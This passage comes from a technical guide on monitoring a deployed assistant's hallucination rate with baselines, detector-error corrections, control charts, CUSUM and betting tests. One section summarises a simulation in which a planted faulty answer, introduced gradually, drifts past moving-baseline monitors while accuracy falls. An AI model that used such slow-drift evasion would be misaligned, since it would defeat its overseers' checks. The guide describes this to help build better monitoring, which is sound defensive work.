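This result comes from one model on one problem, so other systems may have a weaker cycle or none. The pattern is also hard to see in any single reading, since an average of ten such scores typically varies by about 0.08 by chance. But the monitor can easily account for a possible cycle by comparing each Monday with earlier Mondays or, with only four weeks of data, by treating weekdays and weekends as two groups.

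Duplicate questions are another cause. If 50 users ask how to turn off retries, their answers will tend to be right or wrong together, so they carry less information than 50 unrelated answers. When each question appears m times and the flags on its answers have correlation ρ, the variance of the count grows by a factor of

1 + (m − 1)ρ

With m = 5 and ρ = 0.5, the factor is 3, and the standard deviation rises from 21 flags to 36. A day with 510 flags is then about 1.6 standard deviations above normal instead of 2.7. The section on alarms covers a similar correlation between answers within one conversation.

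The simplest solution is to measure the spread directly from the daily counts. Suppose one product area produces 500 answers a day, of which about 23 are flagged. The binomial formula gives a standard deviation of 4.7. If the daily counts in the reference period have a standard deviation of 7, the variance is about 2.2 times the binomial value, and the baseline should use 7.

A cluster bootstrap gets a similar result when the groups are known. It repeatedly draws whole groups at random, with replacement, and recalculates the rate each time. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), a study of AI-written reviews of scientific papers, used this method with 10,000 repetitions, treating each of 82 papers as a group. A monitor could use questions or conversations as the groups, but this leaves out variation between days.

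### When to replace the baseline

A baseline that updates every day is convenient but can hide a slow decline in quality. Suppose the flag rate rises by 0.1 percentage points a week, and the monitor compares each week with the average of the previous four. The difference is always 0.25 points, which may never trigger an alarm. Comparing the rate with the original reference period would show the full increase, which reaches 2 points after 20 weeks.

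Xie notes that fixed baselines may be inadequate for systems that keep learning or changing, and that after a real change the old calibration may need to be suspended and rebuilt. A reasonable compromise is to rebuild the baseline only after predefined events, such as a new model, a rewritten system prompt, a rebuilt index or a new detector, and to keep the old baseline for comparison.

Before adopting the new baseline, the team should find out why it differs from the old one. If the flag rate rises from 4.5% to 5.5% after a model upgrade and the team accepts 5.5% as normal, any fault that caused the increase will become part of the baseline. The team can reduce this risk by running both versions on the same questions for a few days and having people check the answers where the versions disagree.

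### Correcting a flag rate for detector errors

A flag rate mixes the model's errors with the detector's. Let h be the true hallucination rate, s the detector's sensitivity (the share of hallucinations that it flags) and c its specificity (the share of sound answers that it leaves alone). The flag rate is then

f = s h + (1 − c)(1 − h)

The invented detector has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 97%. With a true rate of 2%,

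f = 0.80 × 0.02 + 0.03 × 0.98 = 0.016 + 0.0294 = 0.0454

Only about 35% of the flags (0.016 ÷ 0.0454) are right.

To recover the true rate, first collect the terms that contain h:

f = (s + c − 1) h + (1 − c)

Then solve for h:

h = (f + c − 1) ÷ (s + c − 1)

Here the correction gives (0.0454 − 0.03) ÷ 0.77 = 0.02, the true rate of 2%. Rogan and Gladen published it in *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test* (1978) for medical screening, where the share of positive tests is a poor estimate of how many people have a disease. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) notes that the correction works only if the detector is better than random guessing, so s + c must be greater than 1.

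A monitor that only detects changes can use the raw flag rate. If the detector's error rates stay constant, each percentage-point increase in the hallucination rate raises the flag rate by 0.77 points. Reporting the true hallucination rate or comparing it with a fixed limit requires correcting the flag rate for the detector's errors.

### How many answers people need to label

The team can measure s and c by having people label some answers and comparing their labels with the detector's. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, show how to include the uncertainty of these measurements. They estimate the share of correct answers, so sensitivity and specificity swap roles in their paper. Rewritten for hallucinations, the variance of the corrected rate is approximately

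[ f(1 − f)/n + (1 − h)² c(1 − c)/m₀ + h² s(1 − s)/m₁ ] ÷ (s + c − 1)²

where n is the number of answers the detector checked, m₀ the number of sound answers that people labelled, and m₁ the number of hallucinations they labelled.

Suppose people label 500 random answers from the invented deployment and find that 490 are sound and 10 are hallucinations. The formula gives a margin of error of about 2.1 percentage points on a true rate of 2%, which makes the estimate almost useless. About 84% of the variance comes from the middle term, the uncertainty about specificity. Because nearly all answers are sound, a small error in the false-flag rate can shift the estimate by about as much as the hallucination rate itself.

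Simply using the 500 human labels and ignoring the detector would give a smaller margin, about 1.2 points. A newer method, PPI++, combines the two:

h = hand-labelled rate + λ × (flag rate in all traffic − flag rate in the labelled sample)

PPI++ chooses λ to minimize the variance, and here its margin would be about 1.1 points. Fiedler (2026) reports in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* that *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) also found PPI++ more efficient than the Rogan–Gladen correction. So when the error is rare and the detector is mediocre, the detector adds little to an estimate of the error rate. It is more useful for detecting changes in that rate, because it can check every answer every day.

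If a team uses the Rogan–Gladen correction, it should label more sound answers than hallucinations. Lee and colleagues propose labelling a small pilot set, estimating both error rates, and then dividing the remaining labelling between the two groups to make the interval as short as possible. For the invented detector, the best division would be about 21 sound answers for each hallucination.

A small calibration set leaves error rates uncertain. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* used GPT-5.4 to decide whether pairs of items from different reviews were similar. On 164 labeled pairs, the model had a sensitivity of 87.1% (61 of 70) and a specificity of 96.8% (91 of 94). With only 94 negative pairs, the true false-positive rate could plausibly be anywhere from 1% to 9%. That uncertainty may be tolerable for a common outcome, but not for hallucinations that occur in 2% of answers.

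The correction fails if the detector flags nothing, because the formula then gives a true rate of zero or less, whatever the sensitivity. Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026), in *Catching One in Five*, studied a deployed assistant that takes food and drink orders. In 100 test conversations, its automatic quality gate reported no failures, while human review found 23 distinct defects. The judge model had often detected the problems. In a larger set of 220 conversations, it had written a note about a suspected bug in 125, but the gate responded only to crashes and a few fixed rules and did not use the notes. Before trusting a very low flag rate, a team should therefore insert some known errors and confirm that they reach the monitor.

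Human annotators also miss errors. When Zhang and colleagues had two annotators independently label the same 80 conversations, one found defects in 15 and the other in 9, and they agreed on 8. If the human labels miss some hallucinations, the detector's measured sensitivity may be too high and the corrected rate too low.

### When the detector changes

Suppose the provider of a judge model updates it, and its specificity falls from 97% to 96%. The assistant hasn't changed, but the flag rate rises from 4.54% to 5.52%, or from 454 flags a day to 552. Correcting this with the old specificity gives

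h = (0.0552 − 0.03) ÷ 0.77 = 0.033

The hallucination rate seems to have risen from 2% to 3.3%, so an engineer may waste days looking for a fault in the assistant. If specificity instead rises to 98%, the corrected rate falls to 0.7%, which can hide a real fault.

The first remedy is to freeze the detector. A team can run a small classifier on its own hardware, or request a dated version of a commercial model, and keep the detector's prompt unchanged. But providers retire old versions and sometimes update models without notice, so the team also needs a way to check that the detector hasn't changed.

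Li's method uses a fixed set of human-labeled answers, called anchors, which the current judge rescores at regular intervals. Since neither the answers nor the labels change, a shift in the anchors' scores must come from the judge. The monitor tracks live and anchor scores separately. It attributes a change to the system if only the live scores trigger an alarm, and to the judge if the anchor scores trigger one first or soon after the live scores do.

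Li tested this on simulated streams of 1,200 answers with a change after the 300th. In one test, the judge silently changed from Gemini 3.1 Pro to Gemini 3.5 Flash, which scored most qualities 0.02 to 0.07 higher on a scale from 0 to 1. With 200 anchors and one anchor check for every five answers, the monitor identified a judge change in all 60 runs, typically about 500 answers after the change. With 50 anchors and one check for every 20 answers, it did so in only 4 runs.

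Too few anchors can also produce a wrong diagnosis. When Li made the judge much harsher, the smaller set of anchors reacted so slowly that the monitor attributed the change to the system in 48 of 60 runs. This never happened with the larger set. In another test, which used a real change (a stricter scoring prompt), the larger set led to the right diagnosis in 110 of 120 runs, provided that the monitor waited up to 300 answers for the anchors to react before attributing the change to the system.

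The assistant had also got worse in half of those 120 runs, and the method counts "judge" as the right verdict for them too. It never reports that both have changed. After a "judge" verdict, the team still has to recalibrate the judge and score the recent answers again. The streams were artificial, built from two existing datasets, so a live service could need a quite different number of anchors.

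Anchors can't reveal every change in the detector's error rates, because those rates also depend on which answers it judges. Fiedler had Mistral Large judge two models' answers to biology questions. The quantity s + c − 1, which is 0 for a useless judge and 1 for a perfect one, was 0.09 for Gemma 3's answers and 0.38 for Qwen 2.5's. Using one model's calibration for both can reverse a comparison, and in Fiedler's biology test, one such comparison confidently ranked the better model as worse.

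When a team upgrades its assistant, an unchanged judge can make more mistakes on the new model's answers while its scores on the same anchors stay the same. Lee and colleagues show that the Rogan–Gladen correction still works when the mix of right and wrong answers changes, but only if the judge's error rates depend only on whether an answer is correct. Fiedler's results suggest that this often isn't true. A monitor therefore needs anchors to detect changes in the judge, and a fresh sample of human labels after each major change to the assistant.

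### A judge that shares the false belief

A judge model may make the same false claim as the assistant. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that judges tend to overstate the accuracy of models weaker than themselves, because they mark a wrong answer as correct when they would have given it too. The effect was often larger for models from the same provider.

Correcting the flag rate for the judge's average error rates doesn't solve this problem. Suppose 40 answers a day start to mention `export.retry_disable`, a setting that doesn't exist, and the judge treats it as real. The judge flags none of these answers, although it would have wrongly flagged about one of the 40 sound answers they replaced. The flag rate therefore falls very slightly, and the corrected hallucination rate stays at about 2.0% while the true rate rises to 2.4%. The correction misses the increase because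 it uses the judge's average sensitivity of 80% across many kinds of error, when its sensitivity to this one is zero.

Adding more judges helps less than their number suggests. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.39 between the errors of nine judges, which made the panel worth about 2.2 independent judges. The calculation uses the same factor as for duplicate questions: 9 ÷ (1 + 8 × 0.39) ≈ 2.2. All nine judges were wrong on 5.1% of the items, whereas independent judges would almost never all be wrong together. In about half of these shared mistakes, the judges reported a contradiction that wasn't there. A groundedness check, which compares an answer with a document, relies on the same judgement, so its errors may not be independent either.

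*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) found a lower average correlation, 0.21, among ten judges, but the correlation was higher among the most accurate ones, including those from different companies. Changing the type of judge may not solve the problem. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that language models and models built specifically for scoring tended to make the same mistakes, although it tested only two of the specialised models.

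Hossain and colleagues recommend using a small set of trusted examples to find the mistakes that judges share. For a product assistant, this set should include false claims that are easy to believe, such as plausible setting names and features that only competitors offer. Checking claims against a list of the product's actual settings and features is better still, if one is available.

### Errors that were there from the start

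The main objection to monitoring against a baseline is that a fault already present in the reference period never triggers an alarm. If the assistant has recommended `export.retry_disable` to 40 users a day since launch, the monitor can detect a change only when someone fixes the fault. This limitation is serious because faults in training data, system prompts and old documentation are likely to exist from the first day.

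A team could also set absolute limits that don't depend on the system's history, such as a corrected hallucination rate below 3% in every product area. In this case the overall rate of 2.4% is within the limit, but the affected area exceeds it, with 50 hallucinations in 500 answers. Similarly, probe prompts with checked answers compare the assistant's output with the truth instead of with its past output. Limits miss faults that are too small to exceed them, and their reliability depends on the detector used to measure the rate. An area with difficult questions may also exceed a limit without having a systematic fault.

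People can also audit the reference period before accepting it. For the ordering assistant, human reviewers found nine recurring problems in one batch of conversations, two of which the automatic gate had caught. The test conversations were generated to be difficult, so the gap might be smaller in ordinary traffic, but the result supports reading transcripts before calling them normal.

But audits can miss a rare fault. If a fault affects 40 of 10,000 answers, a random sample of 500 has an 87% chance of including at least one example but only a 32% chance of including three or more. An auditor who sees only one false setting name will probably record it as an ordinary error. Auditors also need to know the product well enough to recognise a plausible false claim.

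The team can also search the reference period for clusters of errors that share a false name, source document or type of question. Over 28 days, the fault would put `export.retry_disable` into 1,120 answers, while most invented names would appear once or twice. This search needs no earlier period for comparison, and it can cover all the traffic. "Telling a systematic fault from random errors after an alarm" explains how to test whether a cluster is larger than chance would produce.

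Searching for clusters among flagged answers can find only errors that some detector has flagged. If the manual has always contained a false statement about restarts, answers that repeat it may never be flagged. Grouping all answers by the claims they make would show that the assistant often repeats this one. But it also repeats thousands of true claims, so someone who knows the product would have to check which are false. Starting with the most frequent claims would find the errors that reach the most users, but leave rarer ones in the baseline.

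## Setting alarms on deviations from the baseline

Once a monitor has a baseline, it needs a rule for deciding when the scores have moved far enough from it to call someone. Xie gives the general form of such a rule. Each interaction t produces a score Zₜ, the software combines all the scores so far into one number Wₜ, and the alarm time τ is the first moment when that number exceeds a limit b:

τ = the first t for which Wₜ(Z₁, …, Zₜ) > b

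Raising the limit makes false alarms less frequent but delays the detection of real faults. The false-alarm interval is the average time between alarms when nothing has changed, and the detection delay is the time from the start of a fault to the alarm. The usual methods for combining the scores come from factory quality control, and Xie doesn't test which works best for language models.

A false-alarm interval is an average, so a rule with an interval of 350 days still has a 25% chance of raising a false alarm within its first 100 days.

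### The control chart for proportions

The simplest rule looks at one day at a time. A control chart for proportions, or p chart, plots each day's flag rate around a central line at the baseline rate. The manual page SAS's *PCHART Statement* places the limits at a chosen multiple of the standard error above and below that line. With the usual multiple of three, the upper limit is

p₀ + 3√(p₀(1 − p₀)/n)

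where p₀ is the baseline flag rate and n is the number of answers checked that day. The invented deployment has a baseline flag rate of 4.54%, and suppose its detector checks the daily sample of 500 answers. The standard error is then 0.93 percentage points and the upper limit is about 7.3%, so the chart alarms at 37 flags or more. This happens by chance about once in 350 days. The lower limit is about 1.7%, or 8 flags, and it is worth keeping because a detector that has stopped working will also produce very few flags.

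These figures assume that answers are independent, which is often false within a conversation. Şenol (2026) points out in *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* that a model that answers an early question wrongly can build every later reply on that answer. Suppose the 500 answers come from 100 conversations with five answers each, and the flags within a conversation have a correlation of 0.5. The variance then triples, as it does with duplicate questions, and the chart raises a false alarm roughly every three weeks. The team can raise the limit to about 9.4%, or keep the original limit and sample one answer from each conversation.

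Now suppose the true hallucination rate doubles from 2% to 4%. The flag rate becomes

0.80 × 0.04 + 0.03 × 0.96 = 0.0608

or 6.08%, which is still below the limit of 7.3%. The chart alarms only on days when chance adds several more flags, about one day in eight. The average wait is nearly 8 days, during which users receive about 1,600 extra hallucinations.

Şenol derives a formula for the smallest change that such a rule can detect reliably. Rewritten for a rise in the flag rate, it is

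smallest rise = (z₁σ₀ + z₂σ₁) ÷ √n

where σ₀ = √(p₀(1 − p₀)), σ₁ is the same quantity at the higher flag rate, z₁ is the chart's multiple, and z₂ is 0.84 for an 80% chance of detection. With 500 checks, the true hallucination rate would have to rise from 2% to about 7% for the chart to have an 80% chance of catching it on a given day. With 10,000 checks, a rise to 3.1% would be enough.

### One chart for each product area

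The same doubling is much easier to detect if all the new errors fall in one of the 20 product areas. The daily sample then contains about 10 extra hallucinations among that area's 25 checked answers. The area's hallucination rate rises from 2% to 42%, and its flag rate rises to

0.80 × 0.42 + 0.03 × 0.58 = 0.353

or about 35%. A chart for this area that alarms at 7 flags has an 84% chance of catching the fault on the first day, compared with 13% for the pooled chart. In any one area, 7 or more flags occur by chance only once in about 10,800 days. With 20 areas, a false alarm occurs somewhere about once in 540 days.

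The limit has to allow for the number of charts. The three-sigma formula gives 4.3 flags for a single area, so the chart would alarm at 5. Twenty such charts would together raise a false alarm every 11 days, though the limit seems strict enough for one chart. The table compares three limits for the large fault and for the smaller fault described in the first section, which raises the area's hallucination rate from 2% to 10% and its flag rate to 10.7%.

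| Flags needed for an alarm | False alarm in any of the 20 areas | Large fault caught on day one | Average wait for the small fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | Every 11 days | 97% | 8 days |
| 6 | Every 69 days | 92% | 22 days |
| 7 | Every 540 days | 84% | 74 days |

Each additional set of charts shortens the time between false alarms. If the team monitors the same areas with three detectors that behave like this one, there are 60 charts, and a limit of 7 gives a false alarm about every 180 days. Monitoring more strata therefore leads to either more false alarms or higher limits, which slow detection.

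Separate charts are also poor at detecting a fault that affects every area a little. If the hallucination rate doubled everywhere, each area would average only 1.5 flags a day instead of 1.1. With a limit of 7, the separate charts would take about 90 days on average to raise an alarm in any area, while the pooled chart would take about 8 days. The team should keep the pooled chart alongside the separate ones, because a bad model upgrade may affect all areas while a missing set of documents may affect only one.

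Not every alarm needs an engineer. Xie lists several possible responses, including recalibration, an audit, human review, switching to a fallback and suspending a feature. When it reaches 5 flags, the monitor could check another 100 answers from the same area and call a person only if those also look unusual. On average, those 100 answers would produce about 5 flags on a normal day and 11 during the small fault. "Telling a systematic fault from random errors after an alarm" explains the investigation that follows.

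Checking more answers helps more than lowering the limit. If it is practical to run the detector on all 500 answers in each area, a limit of 42 flags has about a 96% chance of catching the small fault on its first day, and a false alarm occurs in any of the areas only about once in 400 days.

### Adding up evidence over several days

When a team can check only a sample, it can combine several days of results. One way is an exponentially weighted moving average, or EWMA, which gives the most recent day the largest weight:

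Eₜ = λxₜ + (1 − λ)Eₜ₋₁

Here xₜ is today's flag rate, Eₜ₋₁ is yesterday's average, and λ is a number between 0 and 1. With λ = 0.2, today has a weight of 20%, yesterday 16% and the day before 12.8%. Averaging reduces the noise, so the limit can be closer to the baseline:

p₀ + 3σ√(λ/(2 − λ))

where σ is the standard error of one day's flag rate. With λ = 0.2, the square root is one third, and the limit for the pooled chart falls from 7.3% to 5.5%. If the flag rate rises to 6.08%, the expected average passes this limit on the fifth day. A smaller λ reduces noise further but makes the average slower to respond.

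CUSUM, the second option, adds up the amounts by which each day's count exceeds a reference value, and resets to zero whenever the sum turns negative:

Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + xₜ − k)

In this version, xₜ is the day's number of flags and k is the reference value. The monitor raises an alarm when Sₜ reaches a limit h. JMP, a maker of statistical software, by default places k halfway between the normal level and the level the user wants to detect. In the invented deployment, one area produces 1.1 flags on an average day and 2.7 a day during the small fault, so k is about 2. The table follows one area with k = 2, h = 7 and a fault that begins on day 5.

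| Day | Flags | Flags − 2 | Sₜ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | −2 | 0 |
| 3 | 3 | +1 | 1 |
| 4 | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| 5 | 3 | +1 | 1 |
| 6 | 4 | +2 | 3 |
| 7 | 1 | −1 | 2 |
| 8 | 3 | +1 | 3 |
| 9 | 2 | 0 | 3 |
| 10 | 5 | +3 | 6 |
| 11 | 3 | +1 | 7, alarm |

No day comes close to 7 flags, so the daily chart would not have raised an alarm. If answers are independent, this CUSUM takes about 10 days on average to detect the small fault, compared with 74 days for the daily limit. It raises false alarms only slightly more often, about one every 470 days across 20 areas instead of one every 540.

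For the large fault, the daily chart is slightly better. CUSUM starts from zero and subtracts 2, so it needs 9 flags to alarm on the first day. The probability of that is about 55%, compared with 84% for the daily chart. This roughly fits the advice in JMP's *CUSUM and EWMA Control Charts*, which recommends ordinary charts for large changes and CUSUM or EWMA charts for small ones. Maghsoodloo (2013) says in a set of university notes, *Cumulative Sum (CUSUM) Control Charts*, that CUSUM is mainly for gradual shifts but can beat an ordinary chart on sudden ones too. In this example, it does so for the small sudden fault but not for the large one. A team can run both rules in every area if it accepts a false alarm about every 250 days.

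Lengthening the false-alarm interval costs less delay than it might seem. Itkin uses a classical result, Lorden's bound, which states that for long false-alarm intervals no rule can have a delay much shorter than

ln γ ÷ D

where γ is the false-alarm interval and D is the average amount of evidence that each new observation provides once the fault has begun. Because the bound contains the logarithm of γ, the delay grows slowly. In the area with the small fault, 25 checks provide about 0.8 nats of evidence a day, so making the false-alarm interval ten times longer adds only about 2.9 days to the delay. Improving the detector or checking more answers raises D, which shortens the delay directly.

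### Betting against the baseline

People usually check a monitor repeatedly, such as every morning or after every answer, and stop when something looks wrong. An ordinary significance test assumes a single check, on a date chosen in advance. If a team tests each day's data at the 5% level, it has a 64% chance of at least one false alarm within 20 days.

Betting-based tests stay valid under continuous checking. Imagine someone who starts with one unit of money and bets that flags have become more common in one area. To look for the small fault, each flagged answer multiplies the stake by 0.107 ÷ 0.0454, or about 2.357, and each unflagged answer multiplies it by 0.893 ÷ 0.9546, or about 0.9355. While the baseline holds, the average multiplier is

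0.0454 × 2.357 + 0.9546 × 0.9355 = 1

so the bettor can't expect to gain. A large gain is therefore evidence against the baseline. The probability that the stake ever reaches 100 is at most 1%, however often anyone looks. A day with one flag in 25 answers multiplies the stake by 0.48, while a day with five flags multiplies it by 19.

A single bettor is a poor monitor for a service that runs for months, because the stake shrinks while the system is healthy. After four normal weeks, a typical stake in this example would be about 0.00000003, and it would take roughly three weeks of the fault just to return to 1. Zhou and colleagues avoid this by effectively adding a new bettor with one unit at every step and adding up their money:

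Mₜ = (1 + Mₜ₋₁)(1 + λₜrₜ)

λₜ sets the size of the bet, and rₜ is the difference between the new score and its expected value under the baseline. The monitor alarms when Mₜ reaches 1/α, which makes the false-alarm interval at least 1/α steps. An operator who updates the total once a day and wants a false-alarm interval of 10,800 days for one area would set the limit at 10,800.

This guarantee depends on an accurate baseline. If the normal flag rate is really 5.5%, the average multiplier in the example is about 1.014 per answer instead of 1, and the guaranteed interval no longer holds. Zhou and colleagues estimate the expected score from their reference outputs, so their guarantee becomes exact only as that set grows very large. They also assume that the outputs are independent and that the software chooses its bets without using the reference outputs.

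The main advantage is that the software may change its bets as it learns. In one test, Zhou and colleagues raised the share of restaurant reviews that mention ambiance from 52% to 88%. A language model proposed yes-or-no questions about the reviews and soon found one about ambiance. The monitor detected the change only slightly later than one set up in advance for that change. A fixed monitor that used a written description of the change was slow because the description's numerical representation matched the actual change poorly.

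Their medical test shows that such an alarm can correctly detect a change that is not a fault. The researchers compared clinical notes from the 60 days before and after a known update to a note-taking assistant. The monitor detected that doctors were making fewer edits to restructure notes or remove irrelevant content. Many of the rheumatologists who used the assistant said that the update had improved it.

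| Rule | Evidence it uses | Faults it suits | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control chart for proportions | One day | Sudden and large | Slow on small, lasting faults |
| EWMA | All days, with less weight on older ones | Moderate shifts and gradual drift | An old burst of errors fades from the average |
| CUSUM | Days since the last reset | Small, lasting shifts of roughly known size | Needs a reference value chosen in advance |
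| Betting | All evidence so far | Changes of unknown form, under continuous checking | Can respond to harmless changes, and needs an accurate baseline |

### Testing the limits on normal data

Formulas give a starting point for an alarm limit, but the operator still has to measure how often the finished rule raises alarms on healthy data. *Calibrated e-CUSUM Decoding for Quantized Reasoning Models* (2026) describes software that monitors a model's text for repetition and sudden uncertainty as the model writes. The detector is inspired by betting tests, and its underlying bet is valid at every token, but the software adds a CUSUM reset and each score depends on the text that came before it. The paper therefore does not claim the literal guarantee of those tests and says that users must measure the detector's false-alarm rate on real data.

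The right limit can also differ greatly between kinds of traffic. *CUSUM-Shaped Inference-Time Monitoring and Targeted Re-Decoding for Quantized Small Language Model Reasoning* (2026) used one CUSUM rule on two sets of mathematics problems. The limit that raised alarms on about 5% of healthy runs was 11.4 for the first set and 47.7 for the second, after each set's baseline had been adjusted separately. Using the first limit on the second set would have caused many more false alarms.

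Even a measured false-alarm rate can be imprecise. On the first set, the rule raised an alarm on 3 of 62 healthy runs, or 4.8%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 1% to 13%.

A team with 28 days of reference data can estimate how often the rule will raise false alarms by drawing days at random from that period, building thousands of artificial years, and counting the alarms. Drawing whole days preserves the relationship between answers on the same day. The simulation can't include an unusual yearly event that didn't fall in those four weeks, so the first few months of operation will probably bring more false alarms than it predicts.

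### Fixed and moving limits

The choice between a fixed and a moving baseline affects all these rules. *Control Charts for Multi-Agent Systems* (Helm, Priebe and Duderstadt, 2026) tested both in a simulation. Five agents built on GPT-4o-mini questioned each other about 50 facts, 10 of which changed over time, and stored what they learned. The researchers summarised the agents' answers at each step as one number and set limits around its usual value.

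Alarm limits based on steps 100 to 300 soon raised repeated alarms, although the agents were only learning new facts. Limits based on the latest 200 steps adjusted as the agents learned and largely avoided these alarms. The researchers then made one agent give a planted phrase instead of its real answer, up to 75% of the time. When they introduced this fault within 10 steps, the moving limits clearly detected it. When they introduced it gradually over 800 steps, the limits shifted along with the fault, and the other agents' accuracy slowly fell and stayed low.

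Helm and colleagues also prove a simple version of this result for sudden changes. Suppose the baseline is the latest w observations and the score jumps to a new level. After w more observations, the baseline contains only data from after the jump, and the chance of an alarm returns to the false-alarm rate. A monitor with a 28-day moving baseline therefore has 28 days to detect such a fault.

CUSUM doesn't solve the problem. If the baseline moves, CUSUM keeps only the evidence it collected while the new data were entering the window, and if the baseline is fixed, it also adds up harmless changes and eventually raises a false alarm. Helm and colleagues conjecture that no monitor can both allow all legitimate change and detect every slow attack. They suggest running a moving CUSUM and an ordinary moving chart together, since one may detect a fault that is too slow for the other.

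Their conclusion is probably too pessimistic for a documentation assistant. Nobody is adjusting an outdated manual to keep its errors under the limits, and most legitimate changes come from the company's own releases, which the version log records. The team can therefore keep a fixed baseline and rebuild it only after such releases, as the previous section recommends.

### Alarms inside a single answer

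Alarm rules can also check a single answer token by token, so that software can interrupt the model soon after a false passage begins. Itkin tested this on 2,700 answers from RAGTruth, 943 of which contained a labelled hallucination. The detectors used 33 measurements for each token, including the model's token probabilities and the results of an entailment model. Itkin set the alarm thresholds to give an average of one false alarm per 100 tokens of text without hallucinations.

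The fastest detector combined CUSUM with a recurrent network, which carries information forward from earlier tokens. It raised the alarm 11.5 tokens after a hallucination began, compared with 13.4 for a threshold placed directly on the network's output and 30.8 for a simple linear classifier. But these delays cover only the hallucinations each detector caught, which were 24% for the fastest and 30% for the second fastest. When Itkin counted each miss as a delay to the end of the answer, the average rose to between 56 and 66 tokens.

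Itkin writes that every detector caught under a third of the hallucinations, but the results table includes a nonlinear classifier that caught 40%, with a delay of 17.9 tokens. An operator who cares more about coverage than speed might prefer this classifier to the network, which was faster but caught fewer hallucinations.

None of these detectors is ready to interrupt answers. The average marked hallucination is about 11 tokens long, so many alarms would come after the false passage had ended. The average answer has about 120 tokens, so one false alarm per 100 tokens means more than one per sound answer if the detector restarts after each alarm. Some of these false alarms may be real hallucinations that RAGTruth's annotators missed, but probably not most of them.

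The fastest detector raised the alarm 19.3 tokens sooner than the linear classifier. Most of that gain, 12.9 tokens, came from a better score for each token, and another 4.5 came from adding up the evidence with CUSUM. Lorden's bound suggests that a perfect use of the same measurements could cut the delay to about 1.3 tokens. Itkin tried to close the gap with additional measurements and a different training objective, but these made no clear difference.

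An alarm of this kind concerns one answer. To detect systematic faults, a monitor can count these alarms by product area and day, and treat the count like any other flag rate.

### Faults that begin before the reference period

Alarm rules failed most clearly in Şenol's experiments on long conversations. In each conversation, a model had to track something that changed over 100 turns, such as the stock in several warehouses, and answer a question at every turn. The accuracy of the models tested (GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3 70B and Gemma 3 12B) fell from about 60% in the first five turns to about 10% after turn 20, even when the questions never got harder. Average accuracy was 52 to 59 percentage points higher when software gave the model a correct summary of the current state instead of the full conversation.

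The monitor was meant to learn normal behaviour from conversations of constant difficulty. Those conversations collapsed too, and the decline began at the first turn, so there was no normal behaviour to learn from. For most versions of the monitor, no alarm threshold on measured accuracy could keep false alarms below 5%. Alarms based on the other scores caught at most 11% of the planned increases in difficulty within 33 turns.

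Some scores even improved as accuracy fell. GPT-4o-mini's accuracy dropped from 61% to 8%, while the similarity between its repeated answers rose from 0.94 to 0.98. The model had settled on a wrong state and reasoned from it in much the same way each time.

Şenol then removed the collapse by giving the models the correct summaries, which left only the planned changes in difficulty. A CUSUM rule developed on GPT-4o-mini's accuracy detected 6 of 18 changes for Llama and 1 of 18 for Gemma. It missed changes partly because it averaged 20 turns and then ignored the first 20 averages, so it couldn't alarm before turn 40, and the first change came at turn 34. A later version without this delay detected 14 of 18 changes for Llama, but it also raised false alarms in 3 of 12 conversations with no change, though it had raised none for GPT-4o-mini. Both versions needed the correct answers, which a live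 monitor rarely has.

These models are not the strongest available, and even the hardest questions were too easy to test a stronger one, Gemma 4 31B. A current assistant may not collapse in the same way. The reference period would still be a problem for any fault that develops within each conversation. One possible remedy, which Şenol didn't test, is to compare answers at the same position in different conversations, such as turn 20 today with turn 20 last month. This would reveal a new fault in long conversations, but not one present since launch.

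Combining conversations also gives the monitor more data. In Şenol's simulations, a monitor using one conversation could reliably detect only a drop in accuracy of about 50 percentage points within 33 turns. With six conversations, it could detect a drop of 20 points, and with 18, a drop of 10. In the real data, a CUSUM on groups of six conversations detected all three kinds of planned change for both Llama and Gemma. But each model had only two groups without a change, and one of Gemma's raised a false alarm. Neither of Llama's did, which is still compatible with a false-alarm rate as high as 78%.

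## Telling a systematic fault from random errors after an alarm

An alarm means that the scores have changed, but it doesn't show why. In the CUSUM example, the alarm came on day 11 in a product area where 40 users a day were reading about the nonexistent `export.retry_disable`. Chance, a changed detector or a wave of harder questions could have set off the same alarm. To find the cause, an investigator can:

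1. Check a sample of flags by hand.
2. Rule out a change in the detector or the traffic.
3. Replay the flagged questions.
4. Test whether the errors concentrate on one name, topic or version.
5. Group the errors by content.
6. Compare the start of the errors with the log of changes.

This order puts quick checks before slow ones. If users are still receiving harmful answers, the team should limit the damage before finishing the checks.

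### Records to keep before the alarm

All six steps rely on records that the system must already have stored. CoSAI's *AI Incident Response Framework, V1.0* (2025), a guide from the Coalition for Secure AI, lists what to log for each interaction. For hallucinations, the most useful fields are:

- the time, and an identifier that links everything in one session
- the user's identity
- the full prompt and the full answer
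- the name and version of the model
- the documents that the search retrieved
- any tools that the assistant called

The framework also recommends keeping every version of the system prompt and configuration. It warns that a model generally won't give exactly the same output twice, so a later rerun can't replace the stored answer.

CoSAI wrote the framework for security incidents, such as an attacker planting false documents, and its list of fields omits some that matter for ordinary faults. Besides the versions in the baseline's version log, the team should record the customer's product version and whether the answer came from a cache. If storage is limited, the team can keep full records of flagged answers and a random sample of the rest. The investigator needs that sample to find what the errors have in common that correct answers lack.

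### Checking flags by hand

Suppose that after the alarm, the monitor checks another 100 answers from the same area. Including the day's usual 25, it has now checked 125 answers and flagged 13. Reviewers compare these 13 with the manual and the list of settings and confirm that 9 are hallucinations.

On a normal day, 125 answers would produce about 6 flags, of which 2 would be right. Here 9 of 13 flags were right, so both the number of flags and the share that are right have risen. At the normal rate, 9 or more of 13 flags would be right only about 1.3% of the time. If only about a third of the 13 had been right, as usual, chance would be a more likely explanation. A fall in the share would suggest that the detector had started to flag sound answers.

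Reviewers who know about an alarm may look harder for errors. To reduce this bias, the investigator can mix in flagged answers from the reference period and hide the dates. Reviewers should also write down the exact false claim in each answer, because the later steps group errors by claim.

### Ruling out a changed detector or traffic mix

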